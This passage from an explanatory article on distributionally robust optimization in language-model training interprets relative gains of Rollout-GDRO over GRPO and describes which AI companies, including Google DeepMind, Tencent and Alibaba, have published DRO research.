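| Rollout-GDRO | +10.6% | +10.6% | +9.2% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 10% would raise a score of 50% to 55%. The gains are similar at all three sizes and nearly the same for both methods, although only the first reweights the problems to find a worst case. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spending less effort on problems that the model already solves. Because the methods were compared only with GRPO, it is unclear whether finding a worst-case mixture improves on a simpler rule, such as skipping problems whose answers all receive the same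 reward. Panaganti and colleagues tested the two methods separately and left combining them to future work.

### Research at AI companies

Several of these studies involved large AI developers. Xie and some of his coauthors worked on DoReMi at Google DeepMind, Panaganti and colleagues are at Tencent, and Wu did the work on Dr. DPO at Alibaba. The studies show that these companies have researched DRO, but not that they have used it to train products. The models in the DoReMi paper are experimental, and the paper names no released model that used its data proportions. It does report that the developers of two earlier Google models, GLaM and PaLM, tuned their data proportions on a set of downstream tasks.
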